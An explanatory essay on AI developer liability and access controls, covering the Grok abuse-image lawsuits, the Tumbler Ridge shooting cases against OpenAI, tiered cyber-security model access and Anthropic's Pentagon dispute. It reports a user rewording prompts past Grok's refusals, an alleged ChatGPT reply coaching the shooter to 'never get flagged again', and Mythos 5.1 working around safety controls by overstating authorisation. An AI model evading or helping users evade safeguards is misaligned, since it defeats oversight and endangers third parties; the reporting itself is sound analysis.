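A company is less responsible for misuse if it took care to prevent it. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on child sexual exploitation charges. xAI says he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his prompts after Grok refused them. If this is true and the safeguards were reasonable, xAI may deserve little blame for his images, but only because of those safeguards, since he would be just as guilty if Grok had none.

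Whether xAI took enough care is disputed. In the same lawsuit, it says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Harrison Dupré writes that the center said more than 90% of xAI's reports were useless because they lacked information. In a class action against xAI, one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a photo taken when she was eleven. She says xAI sent the center a single report about him, with only the original, innocent photograph attached.

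## When the company suspects a user's intent: the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. Another 27 people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account because of conversations about gun violence. The company has said it considered alerting the police but didn't, according to the Associated Press (2026).

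xAI's staff did not read most of the requests to Grok, but OpenAI's staff read some of Van Rootselaar's conversations and were worried enough to ban her. The lawsuits that followed are largely about what a company owes to strangers once it suspects one of its users.

### From the flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence sixteen days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. When the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had been using a second account, which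 its system for spotting returning banned users had missed.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Gulf News, *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

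The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March. Seven families and victims filed cases in California in April, and on 2 September teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed about 30 more. Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, says it walked away*, 2026). The province and the local school district sued on 21 September. They want changes to ChatGPT as well as money, including the cost of replacing the school, which never reopened. By November, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had 41 cases before her.

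OpenAI accepts that its software flagged the account, that its staff reviewed it and that nobody told the police. It also says it would refer the same account today. It denies that the account met its threshold for referral at the time and that it has any legal duty to report it.

The plaintiffs allege that the reviewers thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled them. They say Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). His denial does not address what the reviewers advised. The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI decided against contacting the police because "reporting one case would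 mean reporting thousands". They say, too, that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has closed how to resume using the service. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The conversations should settle some of it. OpenAI tried to keep them sealed, arguing partly that publishing them could harm the police investigation. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that a judge rejected the company's arguments and set their release for 8 December, with instructions for making weapons and some names removed. The judge described ChatGPT's responses to a user "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases.

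### What the model should assume

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the model should judge a user's intent during a conversation. In its complaint, British Columbia criticizes the Spec's advice to "assume best intentions". According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school*, the model must refuse if the user signals an illicit purpose. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model should help, and it shouldn't ask the user to clarify their intent just to decide whether to refuse. The model must also "try" to prevent imminent harm in the real world. In the version in force in June 2025, this meant pointing out the danger and suggesting sources of help. The model was not supposed to contact the authorities itself, so any report to the police had to come from OpenAI's staff.

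The province is right that these rules let a dangerous user get help by not saying why they want it. But asking users for their reasons wouldn't stop such a person for long, because they could lie, and every crime novelist and hunter would have to explain themselves too. OpenAI gives a broader reason for restraint in its explanation of the Model Spec. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

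Assuming good faith makes more sense for a single question than for a long conversation. Someone who asks when a shopping mall is busiest probably wants to avoid the queues. If they have spent the previous week describing an attack on a mall, the same question suggests a harmful purpose, and the Model Spec's rule on illicit purposes should apply. According to Global News, the magazine Mother Jones reported that Van Rootselaar had used her first account to discuss attacking a famous real mall. If so, her purpose was clear, and any help ChatGPT gave her with it broke rules OpenAI already had.

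That weakens the province's criticism of the wording, but not of the product. The Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI's production models don't fully follow it. The complaint also says that OpenAI introduced a "red line" against violence only in December 2025, but a new prohibition does little good if the model wasn't following the earlier one.

The ban may even have made it harder for the model to judge the user's intent. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations only within the same account. If a banned user opens a new account, the model starts without that history and again treats them as well-intentioned.

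Anthropic, a rival developer, takes a somewhat different approach in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude should treat an operator's messages like those of a fairly trusted employer, because operators accept Anthropic's usage policies and take on responsibility for how people use Claude in their services. It should treat a user as "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted adult member of the public". The 2023 constitution, a list of principles for choosing between answers, had no comparable guidance on operators and users.

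Where intent is unclear, the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, nearly all of them want to avoid an accident, and the answer gives little help to the few who want to cause harm. But Claude should refuse to help with a weapon that could kill thousands, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Clear ill intent is also a reason to refuse something Claude would otherwise do. For example, it should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to someone who says they want to steal from their grandmother's account.

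Anthropic's method makes the stakes explicit, whereas OpenAI's "assume best intentions" sounds like a judgement about one person's character. In practice the two documents probably agree about most requests, because OpenAI also forbids the most dangerous kinds of help regardless of the user's reasons. Neither protects much against a user who has prepared a harmless-sounding story.

Under the constitution, Claude should consider how directly it would contribute to a harm, and be more wary of causing harm itself than of harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. This implies that a user who lies to get help takes on much of the responsibility for the result. OpenAI takes a similar position in its terms of use, which forbid harmful use however the user obtained the answer. Both positions are reasonable if the user came up with the lie. But Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised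 Van Rootselaar on how to "never get flagged again", by presenting violent scenarios as fictional and leaving out real places. If the logs show that it did, OpenAI has little basis for complaining that she deceived its model.

### When staff tell the police

The second judgement about intent concerns the account. OpenAI's staff could do nothing, ban the user or report her, but in June 2025 reporting required planning that was both credible and imminent. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases.

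A user who writes that he will attack a named office on Friday with his father's rifle would meet either test. Suppose another user has written for weeks about wanting to kill people and says there are guns in the house, but mentions no place or date. He would probably not have met the old test but might well meet the new one. However, more people who are only venting also meet the new test.

O'Leary says OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so the company had apparently begun to loosen them before the shooting. She doesn't mention anyone going back over the accounts OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. That precaution would have taken fairly little work, because the software had already picked out the accounts and staff had already read them. OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar's account would have met the new criteria.

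In the letter, OpenAI also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and work on transparency about referrals. The letter doesn't include the number of users OpenAI has reported under either test. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether reporting one case would have meant reporting thousands, or how many of the reports would have been useful.

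### The therapist's duty

American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. Altman can therefore apologise for not calling the police without contradicting his lawyers, who deny that OpenAI was legally required to. The main exception is when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim.

The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go. Two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. The court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional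 standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The argument for extending the therapist's duty to protect others to OpenAI starts from what *Tarasoff* and this case have in common. OpenAI had learned of a possible danger that the people at risk knew nothing about. It could act easily, and it had already decided that the danger justified a ban. A ban protects OpenAI's service from the user but does not protect the people she might attack. Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the victims, argued in October that the duty applies to OpenAI.

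OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That is true, but OpenAI may have a better answer, because even a therapist might have owed the pupils of Tumbler Ridge no duty to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable victim. Since 1985 a California statute has made therapists liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. OpenAI says that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. A reported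 threat against a mall would have been a good reason to call the police, but it didn't identify the people she killed.

*Tarasoff* also raises a doubt about the claim in the province's complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*, that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The psychologist in *Tarasoff* called the police, and Tarasoff was still killed. If OpenAI had called in June 2025, the police might have visited Van Rootselaar and removed any guns, or they might have found a quiet teenager and left. It is fair to say that a call could have prevented the tragedy, but the plaintiffs will have to show that it probably would have.

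The plaintiffs have another route that doesn't depend on comparing ChatGPT to a therapist. California requires a special relationship only when a defendant failed to act against a danger someone else created, so a defendant whose own conduct made the danger worse owes ordinary care without one. The April lawsuits allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the events, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the province accuses OpenAI of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies, OpenAI did more than fail to act.

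OpenAI answers that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, which makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT was driving her towards violence when she attacked. It also invokes the First Amendment's protection of free speech and disputes that ChatGPT is a product, an argument it may make in *Raine* too. The free-speech defence fits the claims about what ChatGPT told her much better than the claim that staff failed to report what they had read.

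OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's software had flagged the user and its staff had discussed calling the police.

### What a duty to warn would cost

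OpenAI has said it was respecting the shooter's privacy. The province replies that OpenAI's privacy policy, including the version in force in June 2025, allowed it to give the authorities personal data to protect the public. OpenAI also had a name, an email address and a rough location for each of her accounts. American law on stored communications lets providers voluntarily disclose the contents of messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, and the judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that this law applies to ChatGPT. So privacy rules probably didn't prevent OpenAI from reporting her, though they didn't require it to.

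Privacy is a better argument for everyone else. Attacks like this one are so rare that even an accurate filter would mostly flag people who would never hurt anyone. Human reviewers can clear many of them, but a duty to report, enforced by lawsuits, would push reviewers to report whenever they were unsure, because a company faces ruinous claims for missing a killer and hardly any for causing an unnecessary police visit. Such a visit harms people like a teenager who was writing a horror story, or his parents.

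A duty to report could also discourage people from seeking help. Justice William Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that this might increase violence. Some evidence supports him. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that laws requiring therapists to warn were followed by about 5% more homicides. Other differences between the states might explain that result, and talking to a chatbot isn't treatment. But someone frightened by his own thoughts might tell ChatGPT before he tells any person, and might tell nobody if he expected to be reported to the police.

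Therapists are also in a better position to judge. They are trained for it, have few patients, and can watch a patient's face and ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's reviewers see text from strangers, only a tiny fraction of what hundreds of millions of users write, and may not know whether the writer has ever held a gun. But unlike therapists, they have a complete written record of what the user said to the chatbot, and they can take their time reading it. These differences are a reason not to hold OpenAI to a therapist's standard of judgement, but a weaker reason for it to do nothing after its staff have read the messages and found them alarming.

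A narrower duty would apply only to what the company's staff know. In the United States, online services must already report images of child sexual abuse that they become aware of, but don't have to search for them. A similar rule for threats would cover Van Rootselaar's first account without requiring OpenAI to inspect everyone else's conversations. But a company could avoid the duty by reviewing less, so the rule might need a minimum standard of review. Threats are also harder to judge, because a reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image on sight but has to predict what someone making a threat will do. And companies might send many reports that are useless, as most of xAI's reportedly were.

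The California courts may never decide any of this. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia because the victims, police, mental-health providers and school officials are there, where a Californian subpoena can't reach them, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A Canadian court would probably also award much less. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, responds that "the decision not to report happened in California". Corley was due to hear the argument on 17 December.

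If the cases do move to Canada, *Tarasoff* will not be binding there. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court let a psychiatrist disclose what an accused man had told him about plans to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver, although the man had named no particular woman. The court accepted a threat to an identifiable group as enough if the danger was serious and imminent. That covers more potential victims than California's rule, but the court was deciding when a professional may break a confidence, and OpenAI's policy already allowed it to do that. The families need a court to rule that OpenAI was required to disclose what it knew.

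## Giving verified users a less restricted model: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge Van Rootselaar's intentions from what she typed. Such judgements are even harder in computer security, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A programmer who wants to repair her company's code and a thief who has stolen a copy both ask a model to find weaknesses in it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* that it would verify some users' identities and give those it approved a less restricted model. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products.

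Two safeguards limit what users without approval can do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing passwords, and separate software screens conversations for suspicious activity and can block them. Both safeguards also hinder honest security work, and OpenAI relaxes one or both for approved users.

### Getting approved

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI offered three levels of access. In the table, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are general models, and the two Cyber models specialise in security work.

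| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Any user | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with few exceptions |
| Main uses | Writing and reviewing secure code | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, testing repairs | Attacking systems with permission, to find their weaknesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
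| GPT-6.2 Astra | Normal refusals | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and be in a region where the programme operates. Before starting the identity check, she must turn on a stricter login setting and register a hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the company Persona runs the identity check, using a government identity document, "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks, and signals such as the condition of her device.

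An organisation applies through an administrator, who may have to describe its security work and what its team can do. OpenAI weighs the identity evidence, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. It doesn't guarantee approval, even to organisations with large contracts.

Once an organisation is approved, its administrator must choose which staff or projects may use the relaxed settings, and the settings must also be on for the particular request. Users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Under a separate scheme, which OpenAI describes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, approved partners can build the models into services they sell.

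OpenAI keeps monitoring users after it approves them. Its software can still block or reroute requests that look abusive or too ambiguous, and the model can still refuse, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Users who no longer have a registered hardware key can lose their approval. They then have to repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of being approved.

### How the programme changed

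In February the programme was a pilot, with an invitation-only level for researchers who needed more access than ordinary approval gave. In April OpenAI named the first organisations to join, including Bank of America, Cloudflare and Nvidia. It wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government institutes for testing. Its help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* then set out three levels around the GPT-5.5 models, and OpenAI introduced the names Blue and Red in August.

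A test in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much more Red allows than Blue. OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as getting past a login or gaining an administrator's powers, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95.0%. The exact figures depend on the requests OpenAI chose for the test, but the gap exists because Blue removes only the screening software and leaves the model's trained refusals in place, whereas Red provides a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

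The rules have mostly become stricter since August, when OpenAI announced that both levels were available to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can no longer apply for Red. Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably because OpenAI thinks the newer model could do more damage. Individuals now need the hardware key, although OpenAI moved the deadline for existing users from 1 September to 1 October.

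A user's access therefore depends on both a model-level assessment of the harm each model could do if misused and a use-level assessment of who is asking and for what purpose. OpenAI demands more of users who want access to more capable models.

### One model under two names

Anthropic makes the same distinction more visibly. In June 2026 it released a single model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got Fable 5, whose safeguards sent risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of defenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it had previously kept models this capable from the public because it had not yet developed safeguards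 robust enough to prevent misuse.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have identical weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer pair that also share one underlying model.

When someone uses Fable 5.1, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity and flags conversations that seem to be about hacking. A separate model then helps decide whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's services. Users can ask Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in source code, the text programmers write. Anthropic blocks the same request for finished programs, because attackers often have only those. It also blocks requests for exploits, the code that uses a weakness to break in.

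With these safeguards off, Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts at known weaknesses in an old version of Firefox, though the test setting lacked some of the browser's defences. With them on, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking tasks, because Opus 4.8 was doing them. The safeguards also block some legitimate work. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, but it says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5.

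Vetted users can get past these limits through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which also has three levels. Individuals can join only the lowest, which is for defensive work, and need a photo identity document and perhaps a live selfie. A firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them needs further credentials, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and has two testers with professional certificates. The highest level covers critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

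### Is safety a property of the model?

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, yet Anthropic thinks only Fable 5.1 is fit for everyone to use. That fits the argument Narayanan and Kapoor made in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm comes from the web page behind the link. The model that writes the email has no access to that page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

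They make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. They conclude that nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context, and that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception because a model can't verify consent. They still think a developer may reasonably have its model refuse to make any intimate images, since that would inconvenience honest users much less than refusing to write any emails.

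The tests of Fable 5.1 partly support them, because its filter screens requests rather than users' purposes, and outside testers sometimes obtained useful material through requests that each looked harmless.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves said that testing and training models was not useless. The remaining dispute is about how much their exceptions cover.

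Careless use is one reason to think they cover more than the essay's title suggests. A law teacher commenting on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carries the essay, pointed out that people can misuse planes and medicines too, but governments still regulate both so that they are safe in ordinary and even slightly negligent use. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also dangerous when used carelessly, because a well-meaning tester who types the wrong address can aim it at a stranger's network.

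A model can also act badly for an honest and careful user. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with a few similar incidents, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million. Verifying users' identities doesn't prevent such incidents. OpenAI accepts that its less restricted models carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its makers and users didn't want. Narayanan and Kapoor could concede most of this, because they were writing mainly about misuse and said that their argument applied less strongly to accidents.

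Published weights are a harder case because anyone can copy and run them, and the developer can't vet users, watch their accounts or recall the model. The developer has to decide before release whether everyone who might download the model can be trusted with it, which depends largely on what the model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much harm the release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In 2024 they cited a study that found this added risk low for automated searches for software weaknesses and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding on software weaknesses needs revisiting now that a model can write working browser exploits.

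OpenAI predicted in February that many capable hacking models would soon be widely available, including some with published weights. If attackers can download a model as good as GPT-5.6-Cyber, the checks in Trusted Access will mostly slow down defenders. Until then, the checks keep attackers from using capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere.

### What the checks can achieve

A developer might check people as well as requests because a filter on requests can flag far more honest people than attackers and still miss some attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people want help with security work and one in 1,000 of them is malicious. A filter that flags 90% of the malicious requesters and 5% of the rest would catch 900 attackers and miss 100. It would also flag 49,950 honest people, so only about 1.8% of the people it flags would be malicious.

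Suppose all of them apply for verification, and 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones pass the identity checks. The programme then admits 799,200 honest people and 50 attackers, so about one admitted user in 16,000 is malicious.

Whether this makes the less restricted model safe to offer depends on how much harm the 50 attackers can do with it. Suppose a malicious user does an average harm of *h* with the ordinary model and *kh* with the less restricted one. Expected harm per user is then *h* ÷ 1,000 when everyone has the ordinary model, and *kh* ÷ 16,000 among verified users with the less restricted one. The second figure is lower only if *k* is less than 16.

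Blue would probably pass this test, and Red might not. In OpenAI's August trial, Blue completed about a third more advanced requests than the general model (2.0%, up from 1.5%), while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 63 times as many. A completed request may add no harm if the attacker has no way into his target or already has another tool, so *k* could be far from 63. But if it were 63, expected harm per user would exceed the ordinary level once the checks admitted more than about 1.3% of malicious applicants. This is a good reason to ask more of applicants for Red.

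Even if *k* is below 16, the programme can increase total harm, because the 50 attackers it admits get a less restricted model while the 950 it rejects still have the ordinary one. If *k* is 10, total harm rises from 1,000*h* to 1,450*h*. Giving everyone the less restricted model would have raised it to 10,000*h*, so the checks prevent 95% of that increase. OpenAI has to justify the other 5% by what honest users achieve with the model.

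OpenAI says it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 weaknesses in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could give an intruder more control than they should have. If defenders repair such weaknesses before attackers discover them, every attacker can do less damage, including the 950 whom the checks turned away. In the example, the programme would reduce total harm if it lowered *h* by about a third, but nobody has published a measurement of that effect.

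The calculation assumes that attackers apply as often as everyone else, but they may apply more often because they have more to gain from a model that refuses less. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, the same checks would leave one attacker among about 1,600 admitted users, and the break-even value of *k* would drop from 16 to 1.6. But some attackers won't apply if they have to show their face and passport.

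### What an identity check misses

A passport shows who someone is, but OpenAI needs to know what she will do with the model.

Stolen accounts are the easiest problem to reduce. The identity check connects a real person to an account, and the hardware key helps ensure that the same person logs in later. A thief who tricks a user into revealing her password still can't get in without the key. The key won't help if malicious software takes over her computer after she logs in, or if she lets a friend use the account. Approving an organisation creates a similar problem, because one decision can cover many people. When Anthropic approves a company on its Team plan, it gives every user on the plan the lowest level of access and limits the two higher levels to 75 and 25 users.

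Purposes are harder to check than identities. A professional tester could have a real name, a respectable employer and a certificate when OpenAI approves her, and still have them if she later decides to steal from a client. Other users lie about their purpose from the start, as the operators of GTG-1002 did in a 2025 espionage campaign that used an AI model. An identity check would have forced them to invent or borrow an identity too, which takes more effort, but a well-funded group could probably do it.

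Knowing who users are is more useful for monitoring what they do later. Narayanan and Kapoor think that it is much easier to recognise a malicious account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, and that the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. Verification makes both detection and deterrence more effective, because a banned user can't open a second account as easily as Van Rootselaar did, and the police have a name to start from.

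This depends on somebody keeping the records and reading them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their records, but many companies don't want to hand over confidential data. So it is introducing a system in which customers store the records themselves. Anthropic's automated monitoring will still run, but by default the customer will do any human review. A colleague may therefore be the first person to read the evidence against a dishonest employee, and their company has reasons to keep the matter quiet.

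The checks also keep out some groups of honest people, probably including volunteers who maintain free software and have no paid plan, researchers in countries where the programme doesn't operate, and talented 17-year-olds. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. An independent researcher can't apply for Red or for Anthropic's higher levels, however many weaknesses she has found and reported. A large bank can produce all the paperwork but probably has a security team already. OpenAI said in August that "democratizing access" for defenders was crucial, but the rules it has adopted since then make that harder.

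Honest applicants have little chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Some secrecy is sensible, because attackers would use an explanation to prepare a better application. But the checks do go wrong, and OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Blue after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts and lets people reapply after seven days, which gives an honest applicant a better chance of correcting a mistake.

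Verification makes it fairer to hold users responsible for what they do. OpenAI tells approved users that they must stay within the scope it approved. They have described their work to the company, accepted its policy on hacking, and switched on the relaxed settings, so they know the limits far better than a teenager who clicked past the terms of service. But OpenAI chose the checks, decided how much the model would do for people who passed them, and kept the power to revoke their access. If an attacker passed the checks and used GPT-5.6-Cyber to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients, who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, could fairly ask whether the checks were good enough for a model that completed 95% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test.

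## A government customer and a developer's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was over who decides what the military may use Anthropic's model, Claude, to do. Developers ask security researchers for passports because they can't otherwise tell who is using their models, but Anthropic knew who this customer was. The department had also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for secret work. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Two courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

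### From the memorandum to the courts

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the military started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two.

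On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, made the request a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

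Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The military was meanwhile using Claude in the war with Iran. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

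Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order and one of the designations. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, without yet deciding whether it was lawful. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime. They also told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

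### A limit on the model and a limit on the purpose

Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system attacks without a person approving the target, is based mainly on reliability. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. This is a judgment about the model, so a better model could make it obsolete. Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails, but much less than the military about how often soldiers make the same mistakes. A system that misidentifies one building in 200 might still be more accurate than the people it replaces. The two sides could in principle have agreed on a test and a pass mark, as the FDA does with makers of medical devices.

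The limit also permits more than it seems to. Officers can use Claude to select targets as long as a person approves each one, and the military says that humans make the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, since many officers can review targets at once. But a rule that only requires an officer's approval would not prevent him from relying on the model completely and approving whatever it suggests.

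Mass surveillance is different because a better model would make the problem worse. Amodei's main objection was that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to combine the available records on one person into a profile. A thousand analysts could profile about a million people a year, so covering all Americans would take them more than three centuries. A model that needs a few seconds per person removes that barrier, even if the government lawfully holds every record it uses. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but better training could fix that.

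### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Amodei. If he thinks surveillance law is out of date, he can ask Congress to change it, like anyone else. The pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A missile maker doesn't choose the targets, and if every supplier added its own limits, what the military could do would depend on whose software each system happened to use.

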